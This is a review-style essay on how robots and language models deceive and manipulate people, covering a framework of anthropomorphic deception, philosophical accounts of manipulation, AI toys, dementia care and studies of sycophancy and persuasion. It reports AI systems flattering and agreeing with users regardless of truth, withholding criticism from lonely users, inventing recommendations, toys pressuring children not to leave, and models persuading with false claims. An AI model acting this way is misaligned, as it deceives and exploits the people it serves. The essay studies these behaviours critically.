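Saunderson, who ran the Toronto puzzle experiment with Pepper, also co-wrote *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026), which offers designers a way to grade such behaviour. The levels depend on how much humanity a machine claims for itself, regardless of how human its users think it is. Each level includes the claims of the levels below.

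| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When it may be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | No deception to justify |
| 1 | A humanlike look or manner, while admitting that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2 | Agency, meaning goals and independence | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | With a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
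| 3 | Selfhood, meaning emotions, beliefs, desires or a lasting identity | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare cases, such as saving a life |

"I think" belongs at Level 2. Babel and colleagues give the phrase as an example of hiding the truth, because the machine is only performing calculations. They put explicit claims to have beliefs at Level 3, so one could argue that "I think" belongs there, but they leave the exercise coach's "I believe in you" at Level 2. "I also chose that" comes closer to Level 3, because the robot is claiming to have a preference and to be a self that remembers making a choice. They also place a robot that said "it would make me happy if you used my guess" near Level 3.

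The levels measure how human a machine claims to be, not how badly it misleads people. A vacuum cleaner that says it loves its work can return to Level 1 by adding that it is a robot and cannot love things. Pepper could likewise say "I am just a robot, but I also chose outdoors". Fewer people would then think it had a mind, but people could still believe that its answer was fixed in advance and happened to match theirs. A robot could also pretend to monitor someone's exercise without claiming to be human.

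Babel and colleagues want users to consent beforehand at every level, after a conversation about the machine's aims, methods and risks. They name exercise coaching as a possible use for Level 2, but only where the deception has a strong justification. Mirroring may not have one, since the Bristol experiment did not compare it with the honest reply "You chose outdoors". Babel and colleagues say their framework, a preliminary draft, still needs empirical work.

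### Does it matter if users do not mind?

Coeckelbergh's point about paternalism is a reason to give some weight to what users say. An adult who regards "I think" as a manner of speaking does not hold the false belief that worries the critics. A user's acceptance of "I also chose that" should count for less unless the user knows that Pepper would have agreed with any answer, and Winkle and colleagues do not report whether they mentioned this in their explanation. At least one participant seems to have understood it, and did not mind a robot "saying the same answers as you to encourage you".

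People's tolerance also depends on the stakes. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues, reports three online surveys about well-meant deception, run in early 2023. In a survey that used written descriptions, 86% of answers opposed a robot giving an older adult false encouragement about sorting pills, as did 77% in one that added videos. Opinion was much more evenly divided on a robot secretly letting somebody win a board game. Respondents were also stricter with robots than with people. In the written surveys, 71% of answers accepted an adult secretly letting a child win, compared with 51% for a robot. The stories differed in more than their level of risk, but the results suggest that approval from healthy people turning their wrists may not carry over to patients who could injure themselves.

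Some of the Bristol participants excused Pepper because human therapists also make friendly remarks they may not mean. That comparison suits "pleased to meet you", which most people recognise as politeness, but a therapist who told every patient "I also chose that" would be lying.

These participants also can't accept deception on other people's behalf. One who disliked Pepper's friendliness thought it might still help "people who are on their own all day". But lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in a machine, so they may be less able to treat its friendliness as a performance.

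## When does persuasion by a robot become manipulation, and who is most exposed?

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. On most philosophical accounts, a robot that feigns agreement is manipulative whether it does so to get someone to exercise or to sell them something, and the sale is worse on only some accounts. Young children, lonely people and people with dementia are probably the most exposed. The evidence for this comes mainly from product tests and what researchers know about these groups in general, because hardly anyone has tried to measure manipulation by robots directly.

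### One script, two purposes

A gym could borrow the script in which Pepper claimed to share people's exercise preferences, but have the robot end by offering a £20-a-month subscription to exercise classes instead of asking people to do wrist turns. The robot selling classes would say exactly the same things as the robot coach until the final request.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main accounts. On one influential account, an influence must be hidden to be manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weak points in how they decide. The patient and the customer both know that the robot is asking them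 for something, but they cannot easily discover that it agrees with everybody, or that somebody scripted the agreement to make them comply. Both robots are therefore manipulative on this account, but neither would be if it first explained that it agrees with everyone.

Some philosophers say that influence is manipulative only if the intention behind it is hidden. On this view the seller is worse than the coach, because a patient knows from the start what a coach is for, while a customer may take the chat for friendly interest until the price comes up. The usual objection to both versions of the hiddenness requirement is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though everyone can see them. If manipulation had to be hidden, a robot that openly sulked until the customer subscribed would not count as manipulative.

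A second family of accounts defines manipulation by how it affects reasoning. If manipulation must bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, neither robot manipulates anyone, because the listener hears the claim and can think about it. If any non-rational influence is enough, both do, since a shared taste for the outdoors is no reason to do another wrist turn or to pay £20. But by that standard, dressing up for a job interview is manipulative too. The philosopher Massimo Renzo takes a position between these. He thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. On his view, the coach is still at fault when a patient exercises because the robot seems like-minded, since the patient is doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

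Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Both robots deceive anyone who believes them, but whether they play on a weakness depends on the listener. A healthy volunteer who enjoys being agreed with is hardly weak, but a lonely customer may subscribe to avoid disappointing a robot when nobody else agreed with them that day. Anne Barnhill adds that manipulation typically works against the person's own interests, and this condition separates the two robots more clearly.

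| What makes influence manipulative | The coach | The seller |
|---|---|---|
| It is hidden | Manipulative, unless patients know it agrees with everyone | Manipulative, unless customers know it agrees with everyone |
| It bypasses reasoning altogether | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| It is non-rational in any way | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| It deceives or plays on a weakness | Manipulative if the patient believes it | Manipulative if the customer believes it or is lonely |
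| It leads people astray against their interests | Usually not manipulative | Manipulative if the classes are poor value |

Most people would probably say the seller is obviously worse. The method is the same, so the table suggests they are reacting mainly to the likely harm or to who is listening.

### Does a good aim excuse the method?

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. More think that manipulation always counts against an action but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. On this view, getting the same benefit honestly is still better when possible.

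More exercise can justify the coach's feigned agreement only if the pretence is needed to produce it, and there is no evidence yet that it is. Pepper's goodwill conversation produced almost as many wrist turns without feigned agreement, and nobody has tested the honest reply "You chose outdoors".

One reply is that the coach only helps patients do what they have already decided to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. The friend seems justified on balance, though helping her honestly would have been better. A coach is in a similar position if the patient has asked for help to keep going. Renzo would still object, because someone who manipulates you towards your own goal does not leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

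Shlomo Cohen (2025) rejects the assumption that manipulation is typically bad. He counts many everyday influences as manipulation, including those that calm people's insecurities or smooth over awkward moments, and points out that social life depends on them. His argument is a plausible defence of a robot that says it is pleased to meet someone, but a weaker defence of one that says "I also chose outdoors". Such a broad definition doesn't settle which manipulations are wrong, and falsely reporting a choice is a likely candidate.

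### Influence that people cannot report

In the wrist-turn experiment, the similarity conversation added about ten turns but did not significantly improve people's ratings of Pepper. If this is typical, a company that asks customers what they think of its robot will find nothing wrong, and the customers will see nothing to complain about.

The rival explanation is that the questionnaires are poor, as the goodwill scale in that experiment clearly was. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (Van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), a longer study of older adults, gives another reason to doubt them. It measured people's attachment to Pepper with nine statements, and the answers were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.91). But of the four people who told an interviewer that they would miss Pepper, two had scored low on attachment. A questionnaire can therefore produce consistent answers and still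 fail to detect attachment that people report when asked directly. Van Maris and colleagues conclude that researchers need additional measures before they can settle whether robots deceive people or make them attached.

Poor questionnaires probably do not explain everything, however, since the likeability scale in the wrist-turn experiment seemed sound. Rating a robot is also different from reporting its influence. A person may like Pepper no more than before and still know why they carried on, as at least one participant seems to have done. But even with a perfect questionnaire, participants could not have said how many turns they would have done after a chat about the weather, because each of them met only one version of Pepper. The ten-turn difference appears only when somebody compares the groups. A company that tries two scripts on thousands of customers can see a difference that no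 individual customer could, even one with perfect insight into their own mind.

Alan Strudler suggests that a person is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour only because they are unaware of it. To test whether Pepper's influence meets this condition, an experimenter could tell half the participants beforehand that Pepper agrees with everybody. Ignorance would not have mattered if those participants still did about 25 turns, but would have been essential if they did about 15, like the control group. Nobody appears to have tried this.

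### When the robot changes what people want

A robot that adapts to people's preferences may also change them. In *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, Franklin and Ashton (2022) point out that robots learn what people want either by asking them or by watching what they do. Both methods treat the preference as something that already exists. But people sometimes come to like an activity because they do it, so a robot that changes what they do can also change what they want.

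Suppose a home robot suggests exercises and its software scores it on how often the user accepts them. It can raise its score by learning the user's tastes, or by suggesting indoor cycling so often that the user gets used to it and stops thinking of other exercises. Franklin and Ashton warn that a learning system might make people more predictable in this way, because predictable people are easier to satisfy. They think robots pose a greater risk than screens, partly because people in one experiment followed a robot's health instructions more readily than a tablet's.

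Satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence of benefit in such a case. A user might initially rate walking outdoors at 7 out of 10 and indoor cycling at 4, then rate walking at 5 and cycling at 8 after three months of the robot's suggestions. Switching from walking to cycling is a gain from 5 to 8 by their new ratings but a loss from 7 to 4 by their old ones, and a satisfaction survey would record only the 8.

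The survey would also give the same result if the user had discovered that cycling is fun, which is a good way to change one's mind. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to record preferences before the robot arrives, compare any later change with that in people who had no robot or one that suggested exercises at random, and check whether the change lasts after the robot is gone. It would also help to tell users how the robot chose its suggestions and ask whether they still endorse their new preferences.

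Franklin and Ashton's argument shows what could happen but not how often it does, and they report no experiment of their own. They also go too far when they claim that any change in behaviour results in new preferences, since someone can do 25 wrist turns for Pepper without coming to like them.

### Influence that nobody intended

The software in this example does not intend to change anybody's tastes, and its designers may not either. This is a problem for accounts that require a manipulator to have intentions. Some philosophers drop the requirement, while others say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons to the person. A system that keeps whichever line sells the most subscriptions fits this description well, because it would keep "I also chose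 that" if the line worked, even if no one had considered whether it was true.

A robot can also influence people's morals through careless wording, as the roboticists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams discuss in *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). Suppose someone tells a robot to smash a colleague's mug, and there are two mugs on the table. In some robots, the software that works out which object a person means can run before the software that checks whether the command is acceptable. The robot then asks "Do you mean the red mug or the blue one?", which sounds as if it is willing to smash either.

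Jackson and Williams found experimentally that questions of this kind misled people about what the robot was willing to do and weakened their sense that the action was wrong in that situation. The robot had expressed no opinion about smashing mugs, so a rule against robot opinions would not prevent the effect. They measured people's judgement of a particular situation shortly after the question, so the finding does not show that anyone's general moral views changed. A designer could avoid the problem by having the robot check whether a command is acceptable before asking what it means.

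### Children and talking toys

Children aged seven to nine copied robots' wrong answers in the line test when adults did not, and much younger children now have toys that talk. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, describes tests of three such toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. The toys remember conversations, use the child's name and present themselves as friends. According to Common Sense Media, children of five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, so they are unlikely to see that a toy's friendliness is simulated.

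Some toys are sold as always-available companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month. A child who is attached to the toy then gives the parents a reason to keep paying. This resembles the gym's subscription script, except that the child forms the bond and the parents pay. Few parents seem to want that bond. In a poll by the same organisation, 22% wanted an AI toy to serve as a companion and 56% explicitly did not.

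Toys can also put pressure on children directly. FlowingData (2025) quotes a report by the consumer group PIRG, which found that two toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when the testers said they had to go. This pressure is open, but it plays on a child's reluctance to upset a friend, so it is manipulative on Rudinow's account. The toys may also gather information that could make their influence more personal. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), one of the PIRG report's authors says that the toys potentially collect children's likes, dislikes and favourite friends.

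Many of the reported incidents involve unsafe answers rather than manipulation. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that when a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, the toy suggested "Your roof or a window" and added a warning to be safe. The toy did not urge the tester to jump, but it failed to treat the question as a warning sign, and a child who trusts the toy might act on its answer.

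PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, a panda and a rabbit, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a brief test may underestimate the danger to the most attached children, who probably talk to their toys the longest. Child advocacy groups have since asked major retailers to stop selling AI toys (Carley, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, 2026).

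Other toys have taken political positions. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti* quotes tests by NBC News in which a cheap plush toy, one of the top results for AI toys on Amazon, at times indicated that it was programmed to reflect Chinese political positions. A toy's silence can also be political. China Media Project's *I think Xi Jinping is autocratic and self-serving* describes records of what testers asked a Chinese children's robot. When one of them said "Taiwanese separatists", the language model produced an answer but the robot did not speak it. A question about Tiananmen got no response, though it came up only once, so a fault could also explain that. A child can at least repeat a stated opinion to a parent, who may disagree with it, but neither of them is likely to notice that a subject is missing.

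It is hard to say how common such answers are. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' outputs in its assessment unsuitable for children, while only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of answers, some of them to questions that testers chose to probe the toys' limits, and the second is a share of parents. The organisation infers from the gap that the true rate is much higher than parents report. That may be right, since a third of these parents were unsure whether a toy had said something inappropriate. All these tests used adults, so they show what toys say but not what children come to believe, want or do as a result.

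### Older adults and people with dementia

The study by van Maris and colleagues is one of the few to follow older adults over several weeks. Pepper gave short talks about the Seven Wonders of the World to residents of two retirement villages, in eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90 completed the study. For ten of them, Pepper showed emotion in four sessions, through its pitch, speed, head and arms, and was neutral in the other four. The remaining four people met only the neutral version.

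The ten people who saw Pepper display emotions rated it as more of a social being than the four people in the control group did (p = 0.046). The two groups did not differ significantly in their other ratings of Pepper or in their attachment to it. The researchers compared the groups on 13 scales, and if the scales were independent, at least one would reach that level of significance by chance about half the time. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow significantly over the four weeks.

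Two people were exceptions. They scored about 4.1 out of 5 on attachment when the researchers first measured it, after four sessions, and their scores stayed high. Both had met the emotional Pepper, and both were among the three people who called it deceptive in the final interview. All three found the deception acceptable. So people can apparently recognise a robot's display of emotion as deceptive and still be attached to the robot. But the interviewer had explained emotional deception just before asking, so they may not have noticed the deception earlier.

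These results are mildly reassuring about a robot that gives cheerful lectures. They provide little evidence about manipulation, because Pepper did not ask for anything and the researchers deliberately kept the deception slight. The researchers also excluded two people who scored low on a test of mental abilities, although such people may be at greater risk.

Loneliness may expose people to manipulation more than age does. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human after being made more aware of their own loneliness. The paper argues that human-like features build trust and attachment, which can leave users open to manipulation. Lonely people may therefore be both a companion robot's best customers and the easiest to exploit.

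People with dementia are in a worse position, because the illness gradually weakens their judgement and communication. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, point out that this makes deception harder to avoid and harder to report. They worry about dark patterns, designs that trick users into doing something they do not want to do. In their example, a robot that has learned a person's preferences recommends a sponsor's meal kit and asks for a credit card number. They also note that carers have suggested giving a robot a relative's face or voice, so that a person will take medicine or go back to bed. A company could use the same trust to sell its products.

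Personalising a robot for people with dementia is difficult. Many become more confused and anxious late in the day, so a robot may learn one set of preferences in the morning and another in the evening, with no obvious way to tell which to follow. Kubota and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly and treating signs of distress as a refusal. They report no case of a robot cheating somebody with dementia, and they describe dark patterns in robots as largely unexplored. They base their warning on the known vulnerability of these users and on what other technology companies have done. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often such cheating happens.

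### Nudging people for their own good

A nudge is a deliberate, subtle influence that steers people towards a better choice without forcing them, such as placing the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defenders of nudging say some influence is unavoidable, because something has to be at eye level. A robot coach likewise has to mention one exercise first and describe it somehow, so it might as well choose the order and wording that help the patient.

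The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. That does not entitle a passenger to bump a rival off the train on the way to a job interview. Likewise, unavoidable influence does not by itself justify deliberate influence. The argument also fails to justify preference mirroring, because a robot coach must put its exercises in some order but does not have to claim that it prefers the outdoors.

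A robot's nudges also differ from a cafeteria's because everyone in the queue sees the same counter and can discuss it, whereas a robot can nudge each person differently in private and keep adjusting the nudge until it works. The defence of nudging is strongest when the robot can explain the nudge and it still works, for example by saying "I'm starting with a walk because you told me you want to walk more". The patient then has a reason and can reply that they have changed their mind.

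Explanation may not work for somebody with advanced dementia. Human carers often deceive such people out of kindness. One carer told Kubota and colleagues about a former accountant whom staff let believe she was still keeping the organisation's accounts. Some ethicists accept such deception if it serves the person's interests, while others consider it a moral failure because it leaves the person in a different reality from everyone around them.

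Another carer described a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who wanted more than ten ice lollies a day. Carers suggested that a robot could refuse her, so that they would not have to. It could also explain why she should not have one, or change the subject to something it knew she liked. Changing the subject would probably upset her least, and Kubota and colleagues think personalised robots may be especially good at it, though they acknowledge that it restricts her autonomy. If hidden influence is what makes persuasion manipulative, changing the subject is also the most manipulative of the three. She could argue with a refusal, and a carer who overheard it might decide that one more ice lolly would do no harm.

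## What changes when a language model supplies the robot's opinions?

Pepper's line "I also chose outdoors" was scripted, so anyone with the script can find it and the rule behind it. A language model composes a robot's lines during the conversation, so the robot's designers do not know exactly what it will say. Language models tend to agree with their users even when nobody tells them to, and in text they now persuade people better than champion debaters. It is unclear whether a robot's body would add to this influence, because researchers have rarely compared robots with voice or text on persuasion.

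### From a script to a prompt

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece partly by chance from those likely to come next. The likely pieces depend on the text the model learned from and on the text it is given, which includes the conversation so far and any instructions from the designer. Vonschallen and colleagues call the first embedded knowledge and the second situated knowledge.

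Suppose a diner who has just ordered salmon asks a robot waiter whether it likes salmon. The language model's training text includes many statements from people who say they love salmon. Its instructions may describe a cheerful waiter, or a robot that does not eat. The order is also part of the model's input, which makes a favourable answer more likely. If the robot says "I love salmon", nobody chose that line, and the robot might tell the next diner that it prefers chicken. A designer who wants the robot to have a consistent personal stance has to write it into the instructions and check that the model keeps to it. Vonschallen and colleagues warn that a model's personality is less stable than a person's and may shift during a conversation.

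The designer of a scripted robot also knows when the robot is trying to persuade somebody. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five language models and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of the everyday conversations, although these did not necessarily call for persuasion. The models relied mostly on logic and numbers. A robot that uses a language model may therefore argue for a position when it is only supposed to keep somebody company.

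### What the robot knows about itself, its user and the situation

Experimenters can study a robot whose opinions come from a language model by varying the information it has. The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, which Vonschallen and colleagues proposed in 2026, divides this information into three types. Self-knowledge covers the robot's role, personality and abilities, user-knowledge covers the person it is talking to, and context-knowledge covers the subject and the situation.

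In this invented example, a patient called Ana tells a robot coach she would rather skip today's walk. The table shows how the robot's reply might change as the designer adds information. Each row keeps the information from the rows above.

| Information added | What the robot might say |
|---|---|
| None, except that it should encourage exercise | "Walking is healthy. I think you should go." |
| Self-knowledge: it is a robot that assists a physiotherapist | "I'm a robot, so my knees never ache, but I think you should go." |
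| User-knowledge: Ana wants to be able to walk to her daughter's house by June | "You want to walk to your daughter's by June. I think going today would help." |
| Context-knowledge: her plan asks for ten minutes, and it is raining | "It's raining, so I think you should do your ten minutes in the corridor." |

The robot says "I think" in every row, but it gives Ana a reason that applies to her only in the last two. In the model, the robot's knowledge shapes its behaviour, including its words, gestures and tone of voice. Ana's response depends on what she thinks of the message and of the robot. The persuasion has worked if she walks, learns something about walking or comes to like it more.

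Vonschallen and colleagues report a first test of the model, in which 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment choices online with a chatbot based on GPT-4. People shifted more of their resources toward what the chatbot recommended when it had user-knowledge or context-knowledge. Self-knowledge, in the form of an outgoing and assertive personality, had no significant effect. This suggests that reasons suited to the listener persuade people more than a strong character does. However, the personality instructions were a weaker manipulation than the other two, and the study may have been too small to detect their effect.

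Without context-knowledge, the chatbot sometimes made up its recommendations. A coach without Ana's plan might likewise tell her, falsely, that her physiotherapist wants her to walk for forty minutes. This is more dangerous than falsely claiming to enjoy walking, because Ana might act on it.

### A pilot with Pepper

The same group had already tried using a language model to persuade people through a physical robot. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected Pepper to GPT-4 Turbo and had 12 people make three decisions with it in late 2024. Participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three invented charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects and 400 grams of food among five types of ingredient. Each time, Pepper argued for the option the person had given the least, and the person could ask questions before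 deciding again.

People followed 22 of Pepper's 36 suggestions (61%), including 9 of 12 about food, 7 of 12 about lessons and 6 of 12 about charities. Even if the 36 decisions were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. They were not independent, because each person made three. Pepper usually asked for something small, such as moving 10 of the 100 francs.

The pilot had no group that reconsidered its choices without hearing from Pepper. Some people might have evened out their allocations anyway, which would have counted as compliance because Pepper always favoured the smallest share. One participant complied with all three of the robot's suggestions but said it was not persuasive at all, so self-reports may again miss some of a robot's influence.

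The researchers found no sign that people's general attitudes to the topics had changed. However, they ran no statistical test, and with 12 people one could have detected only a large change, of about 0.9 standard deviations. The pilot therefore shows that people may move a few francs at a robot's suggestion, but it doesn't show whether a robot can change their views on charity.

Pepper appeared without clothing or glasses for four participants and wore a jacket and glasses for the other eight. For four of those eight, its instructions also described the outfit and gave the robot the role of a professional adviser. People complied 6, 7 and 9 times out of 12 in the three versions. With four people in each, one very agreeable participant could produce a difference this large.

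The transcripts are more informative than the counts. Pepper once kept pressing its view after two clear refusals. It did not press its view with two other people, although its instructions told it to and those people had asked for its opinion. A scripted robot would have treated all three alike. Pepper also praised people whether or not they complied, with lines such as "It's great that you support environmental initiatives!", and never harshly criticised a decision.

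### Agreement that nobody scripted

This steady approval resembles sycophancy, which includes both flattery and ready agreement and can work like unscripted preference mirroring. One likely source is training on human ratings. People compare two replies and pick the better one, a second model learns from their choices how to score replies, and the developer trains the language model to produce replies that score well. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that such ratings can favour replies that agree with the user, even when these are no more truthful.

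If raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, training can make a model agree much more often. Suppose a model agrees with users half the time, and raters choose the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. In the usual mathematical treatment, the agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training ideally multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/β), where β is a setting that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.5, the trained model agrees 69% of the time. If β is 0.1, it agrees about 98% of the time. Raters also reward accuracy, which should limit agreement when the user is wrong about a fact, but does not limit it when the user gives an opinion, such as that outdoor exercise is nicer.

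Pepper agreed with everyone when following its mirroring script, but how often a language model agrees depends on the question and the wording. Studies of sycophancy mostly measure whether a model endorses people's views or actions, not whether it claims to share their tastes, so they don't show how often a robot using one would say "I also chose that".

Stored information about a user can make a model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, based on online forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Without stored information, between 30% and 73% of replies were sycophantic,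 depending on the model.

When Jain and colleagues added a short profile summarising what a student had revealed, the sycophancy rate rose by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT 5.1, so developers can apparently avoid the problem. The full conversations affected the first three models much less than the profiles did. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in it.

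Designers of robot coaches therefore face a trade-off. Having information about the user made the chatbot in the 113-person test more persuasive, but giving Ana's coach a profile of her could also make it too ready to accept her reasons for skipping a walk.

Information about a user's feelings can also make a language model less frank. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge the same behaviour twice, first as an unnamed narrator's and then as the user's. When addressing the user, the models left out 28% to 46% of the criticisms they had made of the narrator. Most left out more when given information about the user's emotional state, especially loneliness or distress. They often avoided giving a judgement rather than openly taking the user's side. A companion robot may therefore be least frank with lonely people,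 who are likely to have fewer friends to correct what it says.

Robot designers cannot assume that a model will behave in their machine as it does in a consumer app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models through their public apps and through the direct connections that software developers use. The models were generally more sycophantic in the apps, but DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on a test that presented both sides of the same conflict, as told by the people involved. DeepSeek told both people that they were not at fault in 43% of cases through the app and 82% through the direct connection. A robot's maker would have to test the finished robot, with its own instructions and memory.

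### Does an agreeable adviser push people further?

A sycophantic adviser could make people more extreme by giving them arguments for whatever they already wanted to do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how much money to invest, save or give to a stranger. Each person faced ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a text chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

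The researchers listed arguments for and against each choice and had another language model record which ones the chatbot raised. In reply to standard opening messages, the ordinary chatbot gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it in 24 of the 30 tasks, and fewer in two. In the full conversations, it gave significantly more supporting arguments in 23 tasks.

To measure the effect on choices, the researchers compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. A wider gap between their final choices would mean that the chatbot had moved their choices further apart. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, calculated from the published estimates.

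| Before deciding, people | Arguments that supported their leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Had no chat | | 1.03 |
| Talked to the ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| Talked to the more sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, although it was sycophantic. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted a wider gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without a chat.

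Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the conversation and discounted the flattery. The ordinary chatbot still raised opposing arguments more than a third of the time, and people who talked to it did better on tasks with a correct answer. Sycophancy was still harmful, because people who talked to the more one-sided chatbot did not get this benefit. They also found it slightly less useful and enjoyable than users of the ordinary chatbot did.

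The result is reassuring for one-off decisions on unfamiliar problems. Participants had formed their leanings only moments earlier and may have given them up more easily than they would a political conviction or a long-standing dislike of exercise. The effect was also smaller among people who used AI less than once a week. If these infrequent users are worse at allowing for flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, older people who have never used a chatbot could be misled by a companion robot more than the average participant would be.

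### Certainty and trust

People can become surer of a view without moving further in its direction. Naveed and Fain summarise two earlier experiments that found this kind of effect. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people more confident that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the Cheng experiment compared a sycophantic AI with one instructed to be the opposite, so it does not show the effect of talking to an ordinary chatbot. They add that the Rathje experiment found no effect of standard models on attitudes.

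Naveed and Fain ran an experiment in which 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the one without special instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

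People still liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.8 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one. This resembles the experiment in which disagreeing made people trust Pepper less, but agreeing didn't increase their trust. However, the ordinary model was not a neutral comparison because it was already quite agreeable.

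All four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, in roughly 37% of discussions. People became less confident after 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the ordinary one, but the overall difference between versions was just short of significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). A fall in confidence may be a good result if the person has just heard a strong objection, though a company that judges its robot only by customer satisfaction would see it as a fault.

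The experiment could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder manner, and the two may interact. *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 2025 experiment on sycophancy and trust, found that a model that adapted to people's opinions seemed more authentic and gained trust when its tone was neutral, but the effect depended on how complimentary it was. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people rate conversations with chatbots, and the chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic. A designer who gives a companion robot a warm manner may therefore find it hard to tell whether users value its kindness or its flattery.

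### Persuasion on political questions

The strongest evidence that language models can persuade people comes from text chats about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss policies with an AI or a human, without telling them which. They measured how far people moved towards the persuader's side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. Champion debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win £1,000, moved people 8.3 points. The AI moved them 4.6 points more. In a separate test, the AI got people to give charity an average of 15 pence more from a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did.

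The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

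Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, unlike the effect of the human persuaders.

Persuasion may also be much weaker when people haven't come to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, but eight weeks of everyday chats in which the AI worked in arguments for one side had little effect. A companion robot that occasionally mentions politics is more like the everyday chats.

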